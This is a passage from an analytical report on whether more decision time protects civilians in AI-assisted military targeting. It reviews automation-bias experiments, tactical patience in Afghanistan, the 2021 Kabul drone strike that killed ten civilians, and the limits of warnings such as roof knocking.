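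### Experiments that varied the time

Swaroop and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to act as doctors to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. To create pressure, the researchers displayed a clock that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle, though people could still answer late. They counted how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

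In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without time pressure, and the pressure did not clearly increase their reliance on the AI. One reason may be that people who had worked under time pressure kept up the same pace after it was removed. If military staffs do the same, routines they learn under time pressure may persist when they have time to slow down. To avoid this carry-over, the second experiment kept each of its 316 participants in a single condition. Among those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own, people under time pressure copied 59 per cent of its bad answers, compared with 41 per cent for people without it.

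Yet among people who had the AI, the hurried group scored almost as well as the unhurried group, at 74 per cent compared with 77. Without the AI, scores fell from 66 per cent to 51 under time pressure. The AI's help on the other puzzles far outweighed the extra mistakes that hurried people copied from it.

Hua and colleagues found a similar benefit with 129 Americans who compared pairs of faces. The photographs vanished after two, five or ten seconds. After answering, people saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their answer with no time limit. They did so in 17.7 per cent of cases after a two-second look and in 14.8 per cent after a ten-second look. Seeing the verdicts raised their overall accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, with a larger gain after two seconds than after ten. They would have been more accurate still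 if they had accepted every verdict. Wrong verdicts made people less accurate at all three viewing times. The drop looked larger after shorter viewing times, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit, too few to tell whether viewing time made a difference.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a medically important threshold, but the second moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with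 the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

The countdown did increase the experts' average error in cases of automation bias, from 19 percentage points to 28. Overall, though, the AI reduced their average error both with and without the countdown. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because such estimates vary a good deal and the experts never repeated the task unaided.

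The table gives the results for wrong advice. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment and measure | More time | Less time |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment, AI's answer shown first: bad answers copied | 51% | 56% |
| Second experiment, AI's answer shown first: bad answers copied | 41% | 59% |
| Second experiment, own answer given first: bad answers copied | 36% | 44% |
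| Hua and colleagues: relative fall in accuracy after a wrong verdict, ten seconds against two | 31% | 44% |
| Rosbach and colleagues: correct judgements reversed after a wrong AI estimate, as a share of all estimates | 7% | 7% |

Only the rise from 41 to 59 per cent is statistically clear. Other research has found the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and had limited time to reconsider. They usually relied on the advice less when they had less time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, also cites evidence that people accepted AI advice more often when they had longer to decide.

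One explanation that fits most of these results is that hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. This is the AI's answer if the AI goes first, or their own if they answer first and then have little time to reconsider. Hua's volunteers also answered first, but only their time to look at the faces was short, so they had a weak first answer and as much time as they liked to change it.

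In targeting, people often see the machine's output before they assess the target themselves. Maven draws a box around an object before an analyst has examined it, and Lavender gave officers names it had already marked. If the explanation is right, time pressure should increase automation bias most in arrangements like these.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over AI-assisted diagnoses were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to accept its advice when it was right. The benefit of taking longer was much weaker among participants given higher stakes. However, participants set their own pace, so the slower answers may simply have been the ones they found harder.

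### Overtrust without a deadline

People can trust a machine too much even when they have plenty of time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task resembling a strike decision but did not vary the time available. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, and each image had a symbol marking it as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and people could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They had unlimited time to decide but never learned whether they had been right.

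When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they kept some ability to tell which of their answers were right. They were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. The robot had described itself as fallible, but most people rated it as intelligent and saw no results that could have corrected them. Deferring to it when unsure was therefore understandable, though its advice was worthless. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of the decisions the robot disputed.

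Training may reduce this tendency. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's, and then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which is based on that survey, found that automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew a lot.

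After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets would switch to the AI's answer in 8.3 per cent of cases where it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a person or a machine. However, the civilians had scored only 52 per cent in practice rounds with two possible answers, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets, so many civilians may have been guessing. Skill at the task could still explain part of the gap, even though the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

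Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Participants had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, but the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft was visible and did not separate the effect of time from that of visibility.

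### Rejecting a plan that someone else built

If people understand a situation by working through it, as Stewart and Hinds argue, an officer who receives a finished plan may not understand it well enough to reject it. None of these experiments asked people to build a plan, but Swaroop and colleagues compared people who solved a puzzle before seeing the AI's answer with people who saw the answer at once. Without time pressure, the order made little difference. Under time pressure, people who answered first copied 44 per cent of the AI's bad answers, while the others copied 59 per cent. Answering first took 55 seconds a puzzle instead of 41, and the overall scores were almost the same. A headquarters that measured only overall accuracy would see almost no benefit from the extra 14 seconds, even though its staff were catching more of the AI's mistakes.

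Holbrook's participants all formed their own view first, but they usually gave it up when the robot disagreed. They could not look at the symbols again, and Hua's volunteers could not look at the faces again. In both experiments, people were more likely to give up an answer if they had felt less sure of it. When the recognition system was wrong, Hua's volunteers switched to its answer in 33 per cent of cases where they had been guessing and in under 7 per cent where they had felt certain. An officer who doubts a label can reopen the drone footage instead of relying on memory, but that takes time.

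People's confidence is a less useful guide once they have seen the machine's answer. The experts in Rosbach's study were more confident with the AI than without it, and they followed it more closely when they were more confident.

Commanders rarely build the plans they approve, with or without AI. They can question the staff who did the work, as the military lawyer does by having an analyst explain the intelligence aloud. If software has combined the sources, picked the target and matched it to a weapon, there may be nobody in the room who has compared the conflicting reports. Another five minutes would then help only if somebody used them to compare those reports.

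### When the advice is a number

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a judgement known as proportionality. Some legal scholars fear that a casualty figure from software will lead commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. Their main example, which predates today's AI, is the American forces' former practice of setting a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. The number was supposed to determine only who had to approve the strike, but critics say commanders could come to regard anything below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018.

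The pathology experiment gives a rough idea of how far an AI's number can shift a person's estimate. On average, Rosbach's experts moved 48 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without the countdown and 54 per cent with it. Suppose an analyst would have expected four civilian deaths and the software shows 12. If the analyst moved by the same proportions, the final estimate would be about 7.8 deaths without a deadline and 8.3 with one. Seeing the number changes the estimate far more here than the deadline does. Rosbach and colleagues point out that it is generally reasonable to give independent, well-meant advice half the weight. But this is dangerous when the number is badly wrong. If the software shows zero for a house where the analyst would have expected 12 deaths, giving it half the weight lowers the estimate to six.

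Proportionality requires a judgement about how many civilian deaths would be too many, as well as a factual estimate of how many are likely. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice can change that kind of judgement. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then considered an imaginary war in which they could save soldiers at the expense of civilians or the reverse. About four million people in total would die if they sacrificed all the civilians, and about six million if they sacrificed all the soldiers.

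When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. Of those 30, 28 changed it again when the adviser then recommended the fewest civilian deaths. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive. The cadets answered the same question three times in a row, which may have encouraged them to go along with each new recommendation. They had also seen the approximate death totals from the start, so the recommendation is more likely than the numbers to have changed their answers.

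In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), legal researcher Anna Greipl writes that users may not realize that a system's probabilities are not legal reasoning. A high Lavender score, for example, means that a man resembles known militants, but the law may still forbid attacking him. Greipl doubts that extra time would be enough to prevent such errors, because users are unlikely to notice a mistake that matches their assumptions. The evidence on how numbers affect judgments of proportionality is still indirect, because none of these experiments had people judge the same attack with and without a casualty estimate.

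### From the laboratory to the strike cell

Trained staff probably resist bad advice better than most of the volunteers. Rosbach's more experienced experts relied less on the AI, and the cadets did better than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But cadets are not yet officers, and the researchers want similar tests on sergeants and on officers later in their careers. Strike cells also work around the clock, so their staff may be tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired people grew more confident in their false alarms when looking for undersea threats. The automatic cues in that study did not improve detection even when people were alert.

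Another difference is that real deadlines come from the volume of samples, not from a countdown on each one, as Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier paper on the pathology experiment. A targeting staff with hundreds of files is in much the same position. Unlike people working to a fixed countdown, they can hurry through the simple files to leave time for a doubtful one, but only if somebody notices that it is doubtful.

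The gains in accuracy depend on the machine being more accurate than the hurried person. The face-recognition system was, and the puzzle AI also scored well above people who worked alone under time pressure. Software that marks targets may not be more accurate in bad weather, when the soldiers who developed Maven saw detection get worse. Staff in a war may not find out for months, if ever, whether a target was correct, so they have less chance than a pathologist to learn when to trust the machine.

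Laboratory tasks also leave out one of the main uses of time, waiting for more information, so they cannot measure what people gain from it. Swaroop's participants had all the information on the screen and could use extra time only to think. In *Decision Time* (2022), the philosopher Susser points out that a machine may make a judgement before the information it needs exists. His example is a message that reads like a death threat until later posts show that the sender was luring a friend to a surprise party.

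Finally, nearly all the participants decided alone, whereas a strike decision usually involves several people. If three reviewers worked independently and each accepted 8.3 per cent of wrong labels, as Kahn's cadets did, all three would accept only about one wrong label in 1,750. But if they all see the machine's label first, and the second and third also see that a colleague has approved it, their mistakes will tend to coincide and the extra reviewers may add little. Hua and colleagues cite research in which combining human and machine judgements of faces gave better results than either alone. This worked because the people had judged the faces without seeing the machine's answer.

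Orders can also matter more than any individual's bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if the operators have no automation bias. They think this is closer to what happened with Lavender, and that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. If so, the accuracy commanders were willing to accept mattered more than how fast officers worked.

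## Watching a target long enough to know who is there

Before a real strike, extra time can bring new facts, such as whether children come home to a building at four o'clock. Critics of fast targeting rely heavily on this benefit, because faster software cannot shorten the wait for such facts. American records from Afghanistan partly support them. But in Kabul in 2021, drone crews followed an aid worker for eight hours and became more convinced that he was about to attack the airport.

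### Building a pattern of life

To build a pattern of life, a crew keeps a camera on a place while analysts note who arrives and leaves, and when. They can also follow people elsewhere and compare what they see with intercepted calls or informants' reports. For a typical counterterrorism strike, this takes days or more, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

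How long a crew needs to watch a target depends on how often people come and go. Suppose relatives visit the people who live above the workshops every Friday. A crew that watches from Monday to Thursday will miss them, and one that watches for a full week will see one visit but need a second week to learn whether it is a habit. Irregular visits are harder to catch. If the chance of a visit is one in seven each day, a crew that watches for three days has a 63 per cent chance of seeing no visits. That chance is still 34 per cent after a week and 12 per cent after two.

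Long observation has other gaps. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that civilians may not be active during the hours when the crew is watching, and that cameras may never pick up people inside buildings. The picture also goes out of date if the attack comes days or weeks later. In their experience, staffs tend to include places linked to the enemy in this picture but not places linked to civilians or aid groups, so a visit to a suspected hideout counts against a person even though their visits to a charity may be ignored.

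### What software can speed up

A week of video from one camera is 168 hours long, so an analyst would need 21 eight-hour shifts to watch it all at normal speed. Software can search the same video for people and vehicles much faster, count them and match the times to other reports. It can also monitor many buildings at once. But recording another week of video still takes a week. Stewart and Hinds therefore say that nobody can speed up a pattern of life, because it emerges only as civilians go about their lives.

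If cameras have already been recording a place for months, software could extract the routine there in minutes, so the commander would not have to wait. This is a partial solution because the result is useful only if people still behave as they did before. Stewart and Hinds give the example of Kabul in August 2021, where older footage would not have reflected the Taliban takeover or the evacuation.

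Lewis and Ilachinski are more hopeful about prediction because they think software could combine many kinds of data to infer routines that analysts would miss. But they warn that war disrupts those routines, and cite confirmed cases of families hiding during heavy fighting in buildings that forces believed were empty. Forecasts based on peacetime footage are therefore likely to be least reliable just after a war begins, which is when American forces were striking fastest in Iran.

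Software could also help in the last minutes before a strike. Lewis and Ilachinski propose alerts for when somebody walks into the target area, or when new images show something that was not in those used for the collateral damage estimate, such as extra cars beside a building. Another alert would warn a crew that they were following a different vehicle from the one they had identified. An alert could also pause the attack automatically. These tools could help a crew notice what is already on the screen, but the crew would still need to watch for just as long.

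*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping in real time where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

### Tactical patience in Afghanistan

Lewis and Ilachinski date the term "tactical patience" to the Afghan campaign of 2009. Civilian deaths had by then become a serious political problem for the NATO-led force, and President Hamid Karzai was threatening to restrict its operations. That July, the force's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, directed leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. Troops could still call for air support to save their own lives.

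Lewis and Ilachinski give two examples of patience in practice. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that military convoys often used and thought they might be planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew flew around to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. At a checkpoint, a soldier fired a warning flare at a car that kept coming. The air was hazy, so he judged that he had time for a second flare before he needed to shoot, and the driver stopped.

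The fullest early evidence comes from the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, published as *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010). A small team of civilian and military researchers visited Afghanistan twice, interviewed troops and analysed the force's casualty records. They found that air attacks caused 60 per cent of the civilian deaths for which US forces were responsible between 2007 and mid-2009. Air attacks killed or wounded about half as many civilians in the first half of 2010 as in the same months of 2009, although there were more troops and operations. Civilian casualties from aeroplane attacks fell by 73 per cent, and those from helicopter attacks fell by 30 per cent. The fall for helicopters would have been larger without one attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, which killed 23 civilians.

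The timing fits McChrystal's directive, but the researchers did not treat it as proof of cause. Much of the text repeated earlier directives that had achieved little, so they gave more credit to the general's constant personal emphasis. Patience was also only one of several changes, as aircrews began using smaller weapons and attacking fewer buildings. Before the directive, air attacks that harmed civilians killed an average of ten when the target was a residential compound and one when it was not. Avoiding compounds could have saved many lives even if nobody watched any target for longer.

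Deaths and injuries from checkpoint shootings and ground fire rose over the same period, and the total number of civilians harmed by the force stayed about level. The researchers also could not count how often patience had prevented a death, because official reports usually covered only harm that had occurred.

Some troops, mostly below the rank of captain, complained that the directive delayed air support or let the enemy escape. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), a later paper for the US Joint Staff, Lewis reported that the wider effort to protect civilians did not appear to harm the mission or increase the force's own casualties.

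### Misidentified civilians

Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, a research group with close ties to the US military, reconstructed individual incidents in which civilians died in Afghanistan, using operational records and any available outside reports. In about half of these incidents, the troops had aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters. American commanders there had assumed for years that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. By 2022 the researchers had analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars.

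A 2018 report by CNA describes how, in an area of daily attacks, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. The report attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, whereas Lewis usually says half of all incidents. The two shares could differ considerably, since one air strike can kill dozens of people.

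The Joint Staff's 2018 review of civilian casualties denied that there was such a problem. Lewis writes in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that the review relied largely on interviews with military personnel, and that he and a colleague, Sarah Holewinski, added a dissenting footnote. Reconstructed incidents are better evidence here than interviews, because troops who misidentify a civilian often do not learn of their mistake. For the same reason, the incident records probably miss some cases.

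Many of the usual precautions do not protect a civilian who has been misidentified as a fighter. A collateral damage estimate covers only bystanders, so it leaves out a farmer who is targeted by mistake, and a precise weapon makes the missile more likely to hit him. Lewis's 2013 paper recommends tactical patience, better optics and pattern-of-life surveillance to address misidentification. He found that it often happened in self-defence, when troops read unusual behaviour as a sign of hostile intent.

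### Planned and unplanned strikes

If time protects civilians, dynamic strikes should harm them more often than deliberate ones. According to the 2010 study, most civilian casualties came from unplanned uses of force, such as checkpoint shootings and air support for troops in a fight. This doesn't show that each dynamic strike was more dangerous, because most American strikes in those years were dynamic, as Huntley notes, and would have caused most of the harm even if each had been no more dangerous than a deliberate strike.

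A fair comparison needs the share of each type of strike that harmed civilians. CNA calculated such rates for the force in Afghanistan and tracked them monthly. When several worsened in January 2011, the headquarters changed its operations and the rates fell again. No published figure appears to separate dynamic from deliberate strikes.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq offers a rougher comparison. A Human Rights Watch investigation, cited in Lewis's 2013 paper, judged that planned American attacks had spared civilians relatively well. Its main concern about air strikes was the hurried attempts to kill Iraqi leaders in cities. But those strikes also targeted individuals in crowded places, so haste was not the only difference.

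Drones can usually stay over a target longer than crewed aircraft, but Lewis found that they were ten times more likely to harm civilians in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He had access to classified data on the strikes and casualties in that period, according to a Guardian report quoted by the blog emptywheel. Drones and crewed aircraft may have had different missions, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the aircraft. Still, it suggests that longer observation is not enough to make a strike safer.

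Lewis attributes much of the gap to poor communication. Too often, somebody had information that would have stopped the attack but did not get it to the person approving the attack. Drone operators also tended to zoom in just before firing and so lost sight of people approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan had solved this by zooming out for a last look, but Lewis says the problem later returned.

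### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, while US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians. Three days later an American drone killed ten civilians at a house in the city. U.S. Central Command (2021) published an account of that day by its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie.

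In the 36 hours before the strike, the troops at the airport and the strike cell received more than 60 intelligence reports about imminent attacks, some of which supported each other and some of which conflicted. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8.52 a.m. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him.

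The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. The drones followed him as he picked up another passenger and reached the organisation's office at 9.35. Late in the morning the men unloaded bags and jugs there. At about the same time, the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. That afternoon men loaded the car with items that the drone crews took for explosives. Ahmadi left at 3.47 and dropped off his passengers one by one.

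At 4.51 he reversed into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had been all day. A man walked up to the car, and the strike cell took him for an accomplice. They feared the car could reach the airport within moments and thought hitting it while it was parked would put fewer civilians at risk. Major General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the strike, according to the defence publication Janes. The missile hit at 4.53. The strike cell had set it to explode inside the car, also to protect bystanders.

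CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children (aged 20, 16 and 10), his cousin Naser (30), and five more children aged between two and seven.

The military at first defended the strike, partly because a large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives. Investigators later concluded that the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. On 17 September, after The New York Times published its own investigation, McKenzie called the strike a mistake and said Ahmadi had probably had no connection with ISIS-K.

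### What the official review found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then reviewed the case. He found no violation of the law but "execution errors", together with confirmation bias (the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. He called the strike "an honest mistake", according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

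Said had no reason to doubt the intelligence about a coming attack. He told reporters that the strike cell's mistake was linking it to that house and that car. Once the cell suspected Ahmadi, its members saw everything he did as suspicious. For example, he carried a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used a similar bag for explosives. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes Said saying that the suspicion "starts to build on itself" over the eight hours.

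The review also found that a child was visible in the drone footage two minutes before the launch, but nobody in the strike cell noticed. CNN reported that the CIA was also watching and saw children, but could not reach the drone operators in time. Support teams outside the cell could add information only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the cell's members did not tell others that they were about to fire. Said thought that telling them might have led somebody to delay the strike a few minutes and check the area again.

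### Eight hours on the car, two minutes on the house

McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but said in the same briefing that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true, because the drones had followed the car for eight hours but it had been in the courtyard for only two minutes when the missile hit. If crews had watched the house on earlier afternoons, they might well have learned that children lived there, and following Ahmadi for several days might also have shown them that his trips were part of his job. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said also thought the timeline had made careful analysis difficult.

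The false identification also created the deadline, because a car bomb travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would have reached the airport in three minutes. Tactical patience applies when there is no need to shoot at once, but the strike cell believed there was. Telling them to be patient would have changed little unless somebody had also questioned that belief.

Yet they had hours to question it. Ahmadi was at the aid office by 9.35 that morning. The US government funded the organisation, and Lewis writes that the office's address should have been in the systems used to keep forces from striking aid groups. Looking it up might have taken minutes, but he sees no sign that anyone did. He describes this as a familiar blind spot, because targeting staffs consult intelligence about threats far more readily than information about civilians.

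Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that AI could have spotted people entering the courtyard or recognised the office as a humanitarian site. But the strike cell's central error was wrongly matching intelligence reports to a particular car, and AI now speeds up that kind of matching. A program that linked every white Corolla to the reports could have made the same mistake sooner, and automation bias might then have made the crews even less likely to doubt the match.

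### When more watching helps

Watching a target can correct a crew's mistake only if an innocent person would behave visibly differently from an attacker. Suppose a crew starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 9. They then watch him run five errands that an aid worker would be just as likely to run. Their suspicion should stay at 10 per cent. If they wrongly treat each errand as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds double five times, to 32 to 9, and their suspicion rises to 78 per cent. Watching him run more such errands would raise it further, even though none of them helps show whether he is a bomber.

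In the successful cases from Afghanistan, by contrast, a quick extra check helped distinguish civilians from attackers. From a new angle, the helicopter crew could tell children from men planting a bomb. A driver who had missed the first flare was likely to stop at the second, while an attacker probably would not. A pattern of life takes far longer to establish, but it can help in a similar way if analysts learn what is normal at a place before they decide what is suspicious. If they start with a suspect and follow him, as they did in Kabul, they have no ordinary day to compare with what they see.

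Said recommended better sharing of information, a better check for civilians and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. For the procedure, he suggested a "red team", a person in the strike cell who would argue that the suspicious activity could be harmless. Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) quotes him saying that this person would ask "what is it exactly that we're looking at?" He limited these proposals to urgent self-defence strikes in cities. The record of misidentification in Afghanistan suggests they are needed more widely, since crews can also misread a target when they are not in a hurry.

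A red team would have needed time to make its case and someone willing to listen, but not another eight hours. Following the Corolla for longer would probably have given the strike cell more errands to misread. The cell might have discovered its mistake if it had looked up the aid office that morning or zoomed out over the courtyard before firing.

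## Finding another way to attack, warning civilians and calling a strike off

Knowing that civilians are near a target protects them only if somebody acts on it. The commander can change the attack, warn people to leave or call the strike off. Cancelling a strike can take seconds, while emptying a building takes minutes and a district takes days, so time pressure rules out some of these options much sooner than others.

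### Changing the attack

Staff can change a planned strike's weapon, fuse, aiming point, direction of approach or timing. A smaller bomb damages fewer neighbouring homes. A delayed fuse makes the bomb explode inside or beneath a building, where walls or soil absorb part of the blast. The direction of approach affects where a bomb lands if it falls short or long. An office is usually safer to hit at night, while a block of flats may be emptiest in the morning. The commander can also attack something else with the same military effect, send troops to capture the target or decide not to attack.

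Suppose fighters direct rocket fire by radio from the ground floor of a block of flats where 40 people live. Their signal passes through a mast on an empty hill. A jet with large bombs is overhead, a drone with smaller missiles is ten minutes away, and friendly troops are a few hours away. The table shows what the commander could still do within each period.

| Option | 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
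|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the fuse setting or aiming point | Only if the crew has prepared the change | Yes | Yes |
| Use the drone's smaller missile | No | Only if staff can estimate its effects in time | Yes |
| Destroy the mast instead | No | Only if analysts already know about it | Yes, if they find it |
| Warn the residents | No | Many could leave, but perhaps not all | Most could leave |
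| Attack when fewer people are at home | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Capture the fighters | No | No | Possibly, at a risk to the troops |

With 20 seconds, the commander can do little except fire as planned or hold fire. Holding fire makes the other options possible again if the fighters stay where they are, though they may keep directing rockets in the meantime. Earlier planning can also make up for a lack of time, because the commander can switch to the mast within minutes if analysts found it last week. Even with 20 hours, the staff could still miss the mast if software recommended the flats and nobody looked for an alternative.

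On 21 July 2014 an Israeli strike on the Al Salam tower in Gaza City killed 11 people, five of them children. The target appears to have been a commander in Islamic Jihad's armed wing. An eyewitness told the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry into that summer's war that the commander had left the building several times in the preceding days. The commission thought Israel might have been able to attack him elsewhere, with fewer civilians nearby. To do that, the army would have needed to know where he was going.

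In the war that began in October 2023, Israeli policy ruled out some alternatives before any officer looked at a case. Bo and Dorsey, in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, quote an intelligence officer interviewed for the +972 investigation, who said the army bombed Hamas members at home "without hesitation, as a first option", because homes were easier to hit. For junior suspects, the army often chose unguided bombs, which saved its more precise ones. Giving officers more time would not have restored these alternatives unless the policy had also changed.

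### Warnings and the time people need to leave

An attacker can warn a whole district with leaflets, loudspeakers and radio messages, or a single building with phone calls and texts. In Gaza the Israeli military also uses "roof knocking". *The Practice of "Roof Knocking" from the Perspective of International Law* (Shemla Kadosh, 2021) explains that a small missile hits the roof or lands nearby, making a noise meant as a warning that people have several minutes to find safety.

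The time between the warning "knock" and the strike has varied widely. Forensic Architecture's *Knock on the Roof* (2014) describes how the Salha family had three minutes between the first missile and the destruction of their home in January 2009. In cases from 2014 that the UN commission examined, people had three to five minutes. The Independent reported on a video of a strike that, according to the caption, came about 15 minutes after the knock.

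Three to five minutes' warning is too short for many families. Before two strikes on tall buildings in 2014, Israel told residents to stay 300 metres away. An adult walking at five kilometres an hour needs 3.6 minutes to cover that distance, and someone moving at half that speed needs more than seven. Before they start walking, people have to wake up, understand the warning, gather their children and get down the stairs, perhaps carrying a grandparent.

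People can spend most of the time they have to escape working out that they have been warned. The Dheir family in Rafah did not realise that the impact on their house was a warning until a neighbour told them. Nineteen of the 22 people inside, including nine children, died as they were leaving. Where buildings stand wall to wall, people on the lower floors may not know which roof the missile hit, or which way to run. In two other cases, families took a strike on the roof as a warning and fled, and a missile then killed some of them in the street.

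Warnings also saved many lives in the same war. The commission received information about more than 200 residential buildings that Israeli aircraft destroyed without killing anyone, because the residents had already left. In the last days of the war, Israel struck four multi-storey buildings after roof knocks, and it also telephoned some residents in three of them. People alerted their neighbours and helped the elderly out. Nobody died, but at least 25 people were injured and most residents appear to have lost all their possessions.

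Shemla Kadosh calls roof knocking effective and says it goes beyond what the law requires. The UN commission concluded that it is not effective, particularly without other specific warnings. There is evidence for both views from 2014, when the method worked alongside phone calls but confused people in several other cases. A former head of the Israeli military's international law department told the commission that roof knocking was meant as a last signal after earlier warnings. The commission had no report of any warning in 11 of the 15 deadly strikes it studied, so those deaths can't be used to judge how well warnings work.

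Richard Kemp, a retired colonel who advised the commission, saw no reason to keep the interval short, because a warning gives up surprise anyway. His argument is convincing when the target is the building itself or heavy equipment inside it. If the target is a person or a box of weapons, a longer warning gives fighters time to escape or carry the weapons out. Warnings are therefore of little use when the army wants to kill someone at home, which was the usual aim of the Lavender strikes.

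The attacker also has to check whether the warning worked. In *If ‘roof knocking’ was conducted and no one came out*, a testimony published by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli soldier who served in Gaza in 2014 said that if nobody emerged after a few minutes, "the assumption was that there was no one there". But residents might still be inside because they were asleep, disabled or unaware that the noise was meant for them. Watching the building for longer would help only if the crew did not treat the fact that nobody had come out as proof that it was empty.

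Several days' notice may not be enough to empty a district. On 16 July 2014, Israel dropped leaflets over Shuja'iya, a Gaza neighbourhood of 92,000 people. Most residents were still at home when the ground attack began three days later, and up to half left only after the bombardment grew heavier. People in Ukraine have also hesitated to evacuate, according to the University of St. Gallen's *How to best evacuate civilians during war* (2025).

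When people know what to do and have shelter nearby, a few minutes of warning can prevent many casualties. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People began moving quickly after an alert, and the researchers estimate that this response prevented 35 to 45 per cent of the civilian casualties that would otherwise have occurred. The response weakened over the months, most of all where people had recently spent the longest under alerts. If it had stayed as strong as it was at the start, it could have prevented 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties that did occur.

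These alerts came from the residents' own government, and people may trust an attacker's messages less. In an AI-assisted campaign, software could send thousands of warnings within seconds, but people would still need as long to get downstairs. The fading response suggests they may also stop reacting if warnings arrive several times a day.

### Stopping an attack

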